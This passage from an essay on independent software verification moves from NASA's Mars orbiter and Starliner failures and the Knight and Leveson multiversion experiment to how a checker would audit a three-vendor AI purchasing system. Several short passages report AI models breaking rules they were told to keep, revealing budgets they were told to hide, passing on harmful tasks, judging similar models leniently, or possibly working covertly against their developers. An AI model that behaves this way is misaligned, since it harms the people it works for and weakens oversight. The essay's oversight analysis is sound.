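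An ordinary checking assignment might also have missed the error. The spacecraft's onboard software correctly calculated the same nudges in metric units, so a checker who examined only the flight software would have found nothing wrong. The board also found that the mission team had too little training in recognizing critical ground software, so a checker who relied on the team's judgment might have ranked the faulty program too low to examine.

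People inside the project did see signs of trouble. File errors kept the navigators from using the thruster data for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they noticed that it seemed to understate the nudges. They had trouble measuring the discrepancy because the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the Doppler shift they were using, in the radio signal, shows only motion along that line.

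The spacecraft had been sending its own correct figures to Earth all along, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

The navigators raised their concerns by email instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies. Shortly before arrival, team members discussed an emergency maneuver to raise the orbit, but nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the command sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time. Those who were worried could not get a decision from anyone able to act.

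An independent checker might have helped by logging the discrepancy as an issue that somebody had to answer. But the project already had a system that could have done that, and its staff did not use it. A checker would have helped only if the project had taken the checker's issues more seriously than those raised by its own staff.

According to NASA's notes of a senior staff meeting, Administrator Daniel Goldin responded by repeating the existing requirement that programs and projects have verification and validation, including independent checking where appropriate. NASA needed to carry out this requirement better, according to the notes.

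### Starliner

The NASA board's second report on the orbiter (NASA, 2000) described a wider change at the agency, which had moved from "oversight" of its contractors' work to "insight" into it, with far fewer people monitoring contracts. The Commercial Crew Program, which buys astronaut flights to the International Space Station, later went further. Under a fixed-price contract that NASA awarded in 2014, Boeing designs and owns Starliner and its software, while NASA sets the safety requirements and certifies the spacecraft.

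On some contracts, the developer also hires the independent checker. According to NASA's handbook, oversight is harder still when NASA lets the developer follow alternate standards that NASA judges to "meet the intent" of its own. NASA's monitors then can't object that the checker is ignoring a NASA standard. They have to argue about what the alternate standard requires, and whether it still meets the intent may be open to interpretation. The handbook doesn't name the programs where the developer hires the checker, so it can't establish what happened on Starliner.

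Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket during the final part of the countdown, but it read the time too early, and its clock was about 11 hours wrong. After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines when it should have, and its thrusters burned so much propellant holding it steady that it could no longer reach the International Space Station.

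Because of the error, Boeing's engineers reviewed other parts of the software during the flight. They found that the commands for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main engines, could have fired the wrong thrusters and driven the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before the landing.

John Mulholland, then Boeing's program manager, explained in February 2020 that the company had tested the mission in segments. Its joint test with the rocket's builder ended soon after the two vehicles separated, before the wrong clock would have caused trouble. Boeing had tested the disposal of the service module with an emulator, a substitute for the real equipment, and the emulator did not expose the wrong thruster commands. NASA concluded that month that Boeing's tests should have been able to detect both faults.

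Boeing's software had to work with the rocket built by United Launch Alliance, but neither company's tests covered the whole flight. This case closely resembles the valve example, although the mistake was in Boeing's own software.

By July 2020 a joint NASA and Boeing review had produced 80 recommendations. Twenty-one concerned testing and simulation, including a full-length test before each flight on as much flight hardware as possible. NASA's public summary also listed a recommendation to amend the approach to independent verification and validation, which suggests that the reviewers were dissatisfied with the checking. The summary does not say who did the checking, what they examined, or whether they raised either fault. NASA kept the full list private because it contained Boeing's proprietary information.

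Several explanations therefore remain possible. The checker's assignment may have left out the clock and the disposal commands. The checker may have reviewed Boeing's test results and so missed the same gap between the segments, or it may have relied on the same emulator. It may even have warned Boeing. Determining what happened would require the checker's plan and its list of issues.

NASA had also paid too little attention to Boeing. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said in 2020 that the agency had perhaps concentrated on SpaceX, the other supplier, because SpaceX's methods were newer. Boeing's approach was familiar, and NASA trusted it more. The Mars board had found a similar attitude in 1999, a widespread perception that orbiting Mars was routine.

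Starliner reached the station without a crew in May 2022 and carried two astronauts there in June 2024. On the second flight, helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five of the 28 small thrusters on the service module shut down as the capsule approached the station. For a time, the crew could not fully control the capsule's motion, and controllers on the ground restarted four thrusters before it docked. Boeing argued that the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home. NASA disagreed and returned it empty that September, and it landed safely.

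In February 2026 NASA released its investigation of the crewed flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to prove the design, poor leadership decisions and cultural breakdowns. NASA's announcement of the findings does not mention an independent software checker.

Independent software checking would have had little chance of preventing overheated thrusters or leaking seals, but it could have examined how the flight software responded to them. The software normally shuts off a thruster that seems to be failing, which is sensible for one thruster but dangerous if several shut off while the crew are close to the station. It is unclear from the announcement whether anyone independent of Boeing had studied that combination as part of validation.

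### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers can try to protect a system against software mistakes by having separate teams write programs from the same specification, running the programs together, and accepting the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million.

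John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, wrote programs for an imaginary antimissile system. Each program read data from a simulated radar and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

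The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs, but different programs often failed on the same inputs.

| Number of programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
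| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

The test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported implies that, if the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. The actual total was ten times that, about 100 standard deviations higher. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same tests, so contact between students can't explain all the shared failures.

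*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures shared by independently written programs to particular programming mistakes. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle correctly.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown mathematically why this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

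P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in failure probability is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, even though the programmers never spoke to each other.

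### The dispute and what it means for checkers

Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had done much to develop the method. He and his colleagues disputed the experiment's relevance, arguing that the programs were small, the students had not followed a strict enough development process, and a well-run project would have fewer shared errors.

Knight and Leveson (1990) answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had set out to test only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had not claimed that using several programs was worthless. The reply is convincing on that point, because calculations that multiply failure rates assume independence, and the experiment is a clear case where that assumption was false. The critics were right, though, that 27 student programs can't show how large the effect is in professional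 flight software.

The students wrote programs, while checkers mostly review other people's, so the experiment bears on independent checking only by analogy. But the mathematics can be adapted. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to teams that use different methods in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). The chance that a developer makes an error and the checker misses it then depends on whether the two find the same situations hard:

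P(error gets through) = (developer's average error rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors in the situations where the developer tends to make them, and it can be negative if the two have different weaknesses.

In an invented example, a developer makes 1,000 errors, all in situations involving a computer restart, which make up 1% of all situations. Two checkers each miss 10.8% of errors on average across all situations. One trained alongside the developer and misses 90% of errors in restarts and 10% elsewhere. The other has spent years operating spacecraft and misses 90% of errors in an equally rare kind of situation, which the developer handles well, and 10% everywhere else, including restarts.

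| Checker | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Prediction if the weaknesses were unrelated | 108 |
| Trained like the developer | 900 |
| Trained differently | 100 |

The two checkers would score the same on a test of general competence, but one misses nine times as many errors as the other. A manager hiring a checker should therefore ask where its staff trained as well as who pays them. Former colleagues of the developers may meet every formal test of independence and still misread the same requirement the developers did.

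The experiment can't measure the risk of a wrong specification, one of the dangers most relevant to validation. The reference program followed the same specification as the 27 others. If that specification had been wrong about when to launch an interceptor, all of the programs could have made the same mistake, and the researchers would have counted it as a correct answer.

### Which misses more independence would cure

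Independence helps most when a developer is influencing what a checker looks at or reports, and much less when the checker has not been assigned the work or lacks the information or authority to do it.

| Miss | Would more independence cure it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty part was outside the checker's assignment | Partly: a checker with its own budget can choose its targets, but only on projects assigned to it | A complete list of systems, and a rule that covers ground software |
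| A supplier withheld code or a simulator | No, and a checker with no connection to the supplier may find it harder to get them | A right of access in the supplier's contract |
| The checker arrived late | Only if a project was delaying its money | An early start and regular contact with the developers |
| The checker shared the developer's assumptions | Yes, if its people, tools and sources of information are different; a separate company is not enough | Advice from the people who will use the system |
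| A manager overruled the warning | Partly: a separate reporting line gets the warning to someone else, but doesn't make anyone act | An official with the power to stop the work |

Greater distance can even delay findings, as the Air Force had warned. For the Mars orbiter, a checker working alongside the navigators would probably have been more useful than a very independent one that visited only for formal reviews.

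Legal independence doesn't provide staff either, as the 2025 cut to the Pentagon test director's office showed.

Overruled warnings are the hardest to handle, because a manager sometimes has good reason to reject one. The handbook recommends that the checker's plan explain how to take a disagreement to a higher level, and that checkers support their claims with evidence when a developer disputes them. The Mars board went further, wanting staff to raise a concern as high as necessary to get attention, and managers to keep the person who raised it informed until they had formally closed it.

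## What a checker of a multi-vendor agent system would need

Suppose a manufacturer buys its parts through three AI agents, each running on a different company's model. The planner reads the stock records and production schedule and writes purchase requests. The negotiator agrees terms with sellers by email. The approver compares each invoice with the agreed terms and releases the payment. This system is a little ahead of current practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted companies for the Australian government and had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

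One day the planner requests 500 brackets and sends the approver a limit of $10 each. The negotiator, instructed to get the lowest unit price, agrees to buy 1,000 at $8.50. The invoice matches the deal and the unit price is under the limit, so the approver pays $8,500. The manufacturer expected to spend at most $5,000 and now has 500 brackets it doesn't need. All three agents followed their instructions, so this is an integration defect.

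Adding a rule about quantities would fix that fault but not others. Validation would be needed to catch a missing requirement, such as a delivery date. If the factory needs the brackets by Friday and no instruction includes a date, the negotiator may choose a cheaper seller who delivers in three weeks.

### Who answers for the whole system

The manufacturer is the integrator here because it chose the models, wrote their instructions and connected them to its tools. If it hired a contractor for this work, the contract would have to say which of the two is responsible for the whole system. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement, in which one organization governs every agent, "singular governance". The manufacturer can change any instruction or switch the system off, but it can't change the models themselves.

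The manufacturer's control shrinks if a seller starts using its own AI agent to answer the negotiator's emails. The manufacturer can't inspect that agent or demand notice of its updates. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where several organizations agree on shared rules from open environments where nobody sets rules. In both, the manufacturer is the integrator for only its own side.

Sometimes nobody holds the role. Purchasing might buy the planner and finance the approver, while the negotiator arrives as a new feature of the company's email software. This is plausible because Reid and colleagues report that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software. They also report that agents working for different employees may affect each other through shared documents and calendars.

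A checker could log the bracket purchase as an issue, but finance would reply that the approver worked correctly, purchasing would say the same of the planner, and both would be right. No one would have the job of writing the missing rule about quantities. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, with responsibility spreading across owners, users and designers when agents set off one another's actions. The checker should report that no one has this job to a manager senior enough to appoint an integrator. It shouldn't take the role itself, because it would then be judging its own decisions.

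### The job description

The checker's job is to establish whether the three agents together buy what the factory needs, within the amounts the manufacturer has authorized. Its duties would be to:

- read the instructions for all three agents side by side and log any gaps and contradictions
- trace sample orders from the stock record to the payment
- run the whole system on ordinary orders, and on bad ones such as a duplicate invoice, a missing message or a dishonest seller
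- give each issue a severity and follow it until the integrator records what it decided
- repeat the affected tests before an update goes into use, and report any serious issue that is still open

The checker wouldn't repair the system or decide whether it runs. The integrator would do both, and would have to record a waiver before using an unchecked update. At least one member of the checker's team should have worked in purchasing, because a team of only AI engineers might share the vendors' assumptions.

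The negotiator needs particular attention because it deals with outsiders. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated sales in which some buyer agents paid more than the listed price, many revealed their budgets despite instructions not to, and some negotiations never ended.

To do this work, the checker needs six things from the integrator and the vendors:

| What the checker needs | Why it matters in the example |
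|---|---|
| Each agent's instructions and tool permissions | They show that nobody told the approver to compare quantities |
| Logs of the messages between agents | They show where 500 brackets became 1,000 |
| Fixed model versions | Test results apply only to the versions tested |
| Notice of updates | The checker can test a new version before it handles real orders |
| A test copy of the whole system | The checker can try dishonest sellers without spending real money |
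| The right to report to someone other than a vendor | A vendor can't delay or soften a finding about its own model |

A checker would need more than a model's version number to identify the system under test. The 2026 survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* says the definition of a release can also include the prompts (written instructions), the packaged software that runs the agent, and the agent's tools, permissions and approval rules. The survey adds that a company can keep a record of alerts and approved versions without validating each change.

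The logs are easier to check if the agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, a measure that Reid and colleagues rate among the most effective. If the agents had used a form with fields for the quantities requested and agreed, ordinary software could have stopped the bracket payment.

Managerial independence requires the checker to report to neither a vendor nor the purchasing director who assembled the system, since the director is also a developer. The checker should report to the board's audit committee, which should also set the checker's budget.

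This checker would have to rely on tests more than NASA's checkers do, because a model's behavior depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like code. A model's output can differ between two runs of the same order, so a single success proves little. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of orders, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, that chance falls below 5% after about 300 tests. The agent would therefore have to pass that many in a row before the checker could be reasonably confident that the failure rate is under 1%, and the test orders would have to resemble the real ones.

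### Models that passed alone and failed together

Vendors' tests of each model can't replace these tests of the whole system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents together may be able to do something forbidden that neither can do alone. In the purchasing system, the negotiator can edit the sellers' bank details but can't make payments, and the approver can make payments but can't edit the details. If a fraudulent email leads the negotiator to enter a thief's account number, the approver will pay the thief.

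A proof shows that such failures are possible, not how often they happen. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured them by having 32 models solve small mazes alone, then pairing each model with a copy of itself. Each copy saw about half of the map, and the two had to agree on every move. To separate poor cooperation from trouble with split information, the researchers also gave a single model both halves. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in pairs.

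One failure resembles the faulty engine valve. An agent running on xAI's Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start and finish were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent's first messages exposed the mismatch.

Davidson and colleagues also paired models from different companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means a complete route.

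*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven companies, with 50 runs of each combination. The weakest models' success rates fell by about half when they worked in pairs instead of alone, and the strongest models lost much less. In failed runs, the agents often stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask for missing information, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. Instructions aimed at these habits recovered about 38% of the loss.

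Their three mixed pairs all included a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of it scored 0.35, and two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87. One of each scored 0.73, below the strong pair but well above the weak one.

Puzzles differ from purchases, and an integrator can set the message format in advance, which would prevent the row and column error. Losses may also shrink as models improve. But the integrator can't just choose the models with the best individual scores. Among large general-purpose models, *Compositional RL* (2026) found no significant link between a model's score alone and its performance in combination.

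An agent can also break a rule that was given only to another agent. A manufacturer's legal department might ban a seller, for example, while its negotiating agent is never told. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), each agent received only its own department's policies. In risky cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke another department's rule 14% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did so 98% of the time.

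The evidence on deliberately harmful requests is more mixed. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then in pairs where one copy of a model could delegate the work to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 15 tasks alone. In pairs, the second copy fully carried out the instructions it received on 38. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number fell from 10 to 2 because the first copy usually refused and rarely passed on a harmful request.

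The DeepSeek result probably overstates the effect of delegation, because the first copy was also under pressure to finish the task and the single model was not. Without that pressure, the first copy passed on harmful instructions in 14 tasks, about the same as the 15 that the model had carried out alone. The second copy still completed 23 tasks, but the first copy may already have removed the harmful part from some of them.

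A checker also can't assume that a safeguard tested on one vendor's model will work on another's, because the same safeguard can help one model and hurt another. When Ying and colleagues warned the first copy that it would be held responsible for whatever the second did, the number of tasks completed fell from 38 to 11 for DeepSeek but rose from 18 to 26 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Twelve interfaces and sixty rechecks

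In the purchasing system, each agent has these connections:

| Agent | Other agents | Tools | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Negotiator, approver | Stock and schedule database | Purchasing manager | 4 |
| Negotiator | Planner, approver | Email, supplier file | Purchasing manager, sellers | 6 |
| Approver | Planner, negotiator | Supplier file, payment system | Purchasing manager | 5 |

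The table's totals add up to 15, but it lists each of the three links between agents twice, so there are 12 interfaces. A fourth agent that exchanges messages with the others would add three more interfaces, plus its links to tools and people. More agents can also mean more failures. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

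If each vendor updates its model four times a year, there are 12 updates a year. Rechecking only the updated model's interfaces takes 4 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 60 interface checks a year, while rechecking all 12 interfaces after every update takes 144.

The Shuttle had roughly one software release a year, and its checkers could see which lines of code had changed. An updated model, by contrast, may behave differently on any order. One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that, even if a team changes nothing itself, "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve". *MuninAI* (2026) cites tests in which a more advanced model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialized ones worse.

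The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of updates. With four updates, each of the three models has five versions during the year, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. If the manufacturer installs one update at a time, it runs only 13 of them. A fourth model would raise the possible combinations to 625. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that this growth makes full coverage impractical. If versions are fixed, the checker has to test only the combinations that the manufacturer plans to run.

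*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. If each recheck took three working days, the purchasing system would stop for 36 days a year, about a seventh of its working time. The manufacturer could instead keep the old versions running and install all three vendors' updates together once a quarter. That would take four rechecks of 12 interfaces, or 48 interface checks a year, but when a test failed, the checker would have to find out which of the three updates had caused it. This would work only if the vendors kept the old versions available.

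Automated tests can reduce the work of each recheck. The MuninAI software comes with a fixed set of questions that takes one night to run on a new model. *AgentEval* (2026) detected 94% of performance drops across six kinds of simulated update, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Such tools mainly show whether a system still does what it did before. They wouldn't have flagged the extra brackets if the tests hadn't covered quantities.

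Alternatively, each vendor could test its model once against a shared reference agent. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose that two agents can work together only if they interpret "mid-June" as dates at most two days apart, and that the reference agent uses June 10. One vendor's model uses June 8 and another's uses June 12. Both pass, but their dates are four days apart, so they can't work together.

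A second reference agent can solve the problem. If the two reference agents use June 9 and June 11, a model can pass against both only by choosing June 9, 10 or 11, and any two of those dates are close enough. Li and colleagues prove that adding reference agents increases the number of designs that will work with every other design that passes. That could spare the checker many rechecks, but somebody would have to publish the right set of reference agents. Their case studies cover vehicle braking and warehouse routing, where safe behavior is much easier to define than in a negotiation.

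### The price at the Shuttle's and Goddard's rates

Suppose the manufacturer spends $2 million a year on the system, including staff and model fees, a day of checking costs $1,500, and the first full check takes 30 days. Outside checkers added at most about 3% to the Shuttle's annual software spending, while checking in the Goddard experiment took 16% to 18% as much effort as development.

| | At the Shuttle's 3% | At Goddard's 16% to 18% |
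|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $60,000 | $320,000 to $360,000 |
| Days of checking | 40 | 213 to 240 |
| Days left after the first check | 10 | 183 to 210 |
| Days for each of 12 separate updates | Less than 1 | 15 to 17.5 |
| Days for each of 4 quarterly updates | 2.5 | 46 to 52.5 |

At the Shuttle's rate, each of the 60 interface checks would get about 80 minutes. That might be enough to run automated tests and read the failures, but not to investigate a new kind of fault. Goddard's rate would allow at least three days per check.

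The 3% figure is also misleadingly low for a small system, because it paid for 24 people on the Shuttle but pays for only a fifth of one person here. The Goddard figure comes from a single period of development, so applying it every year is an assumption, justified here by how often the models change. The Goddard figure also leaves out the time the manufacturer's staff would spend answering the checker.

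If the surplus brackets were worthless, the bracket mistake would cost $3,500. The checker would have to prevent about 17 such mistakes a year to repay its cost at the lower price, and 91 to 103 at the higher one. A company that buys a few thousand dollars' worth of parts at a time might reasonably choose automated tests and a spending limit instead. The checker could still be worth its cost if it prevented one large fraudulent payment.

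### Using one company's model to check another's

The manufacturer's approver comes from a different company than its planner and negotiator. That separation helps if a vendor might favor its own product, but much less if the models make the same mistakes, as the student programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment did. The manufacturer may therefore be wrong to treat the approver as a cheap independent checker.

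Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. One dataset had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

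Suppose the negotiator and the approver both misread the same 50 invoices, each of which can be misread in three ways. If each picked a misreading at random, they would agree on about 17 invoices, and their disagreements would expose the other 33. At the 60% rate they would agree on 30, so nearly twice as many wrong payments would go out.

Using models from different companies reduced the overlap in errors only slightly. In the first dataset, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched about two percentage points more often than models of similar accuracy from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Replacing all three models with better ones could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining errors harder to catch.

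Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. Multiple-choice questions also limit the ways to be wrong, while an invoice can usually be wrong in more ways. But other tests have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that some model had given.

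*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, also found wrong answers that the models shared and gave consistently. It covered only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it would have made the same ones. It underrated models more accurate than itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges favored models similar to themselves.

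The checker should therefore measure the overlap before relying on the approver. It could prepare several hundred orders with known correct answers, including some with mistakes that the planner and negotiator have made before, and count how many of the faulty orders the approver lets through. Ordinary software can compare quantities, totals and bank details without sharing the models' error patterns. People should review a random sample of the payments on which all three agents agreed, since no disagreement would flag them.

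## Which organizations could take the role

The manufacturer with the three purchasing agents could turn to a government institute that tests AI models, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a commercial auditor. It could also appoint its own team, or the federal government could set up a research center for the work. California and Illinois passed laws on auditing AI in 2026. Since that summer, legislators and AI companies have created many new roles for outside checkers, but nearly all of them cover one company's models at a time.

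### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, so taxpayers fund it. Developers let it test their models by agreement, often before release, and it publishes some of the results. It can't demand access to a model or block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, works on similar terms.

In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable AI models, called frontier models, before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August the White House called in the leading AI companies to clear up confusion about regulation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not sharing its rules publicly and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about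 it. The manufacturer would be in the same position as those smaller companies. It might learn that a model had gone through a government review, but not what the reviewers had tried.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much more power. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Its authority over finished AI systems is narrower. Article 75 gives it supervision of a system when the same company developed both the system and the underlying model. A fourth company built the purchasing system on three vendors' models, so a national regulator would supervise it, if the Act's requirements applied to it.

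The Act does put duties on integrators of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider can be a company that assembled the system from other companies' models. Article 25 also requires that company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. Vietnam goes further on testing by requiring audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

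But buying brackets isn't a high-risk use. Even for most high-risk uses, the EU AI Act lets the provider do the assessment itself, so it doesn't guarantee an independent checker. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk uses now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

None of these institutes appears to have published a test of a working system that combines several vendors' models. The published experiments that paired different companies' models, such as those in *The Collaboration Gap*, came from research groups and used puzzles.

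### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

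The name "embedded evaluators" conflicts with the IEEE's classification, in which an embedded team is part of the development group. These evaluators belong to other organizations, and if they keep their own management and budget, they are closer to the "integrated" form.

Whether embedded evaluators could take the role depends on the terms of their work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that have full editorial control over their findings. The signatories objected to payment only if it depends on the result. They also wanted each company to take in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

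OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and of monitoring, during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
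- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

The four organizations can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. No customer could get this access. But each organization has a defined topic, and if OpenAI chose the topics, the evaluators lack part of the technical independence that NASA requires. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) raises a broader doubt about whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight.

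This work covers only part of what the manufacturer needs to know. If the approver runs on an OpenAI model, the evaluators might discover that the model deceives its users in certain situations, which the manufacturer would struggle to find out itself. But they would have no reason to check whether the planner, which comes from another vendor, sends a price limit without a quantity. An evaluator can warn the model's developer and, if its terms allow, the public, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

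### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

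The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or set a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they aimed to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027. There could therefore be six auditors, each using a different method and hired by the company it examines.

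Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit these auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose an undemanding one, and without a shared method outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has.

The board committee is a better feature because it receives the auditor's reports, so a manager worried about a release date has less chance to soften a finding. The manufacturer's audit committee would serve the same purpose.

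The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the accord's only commitment that extends beyond a single company's models. They could use those meetings to agree on terms that a multi-vendor checker needs, such as how much notice customers get of an update and how long the old version stays available. The published wording refers more generally to improving the safety of "their systems."

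### Illinois: a duty on the company that trains the model

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The yearly audits begin in 2028.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer," a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. The manufacturer has no duty under the act because it rents its models.

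The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software." The manufacturer is that third party. The act regulates the vendor up to the handover, but not how the manufacturer combines the model with other software.

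One possible exception is a large manufacturer that fine-tunes a vendor's model, meaning it trains the finished model further to adapt it. The manufacturer might then be a frontier developer itself, because the count of computing power includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The wording seems meant for companies that modify their own earlier models, but a cautious lawyer would want to check.

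The harms that the act covers are also much larger than the loss in the purchasing system. A "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, while the surplus brackets cost $3,500. The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to it. But it's hardest to say which model contributed when the defect is in the integration. In the bracket purchase, each vendor could argue that its model had followed instructions.

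The auditors themselves have a fairly strong position. Under the Senate's version:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not in a way that depends on the result.
- The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
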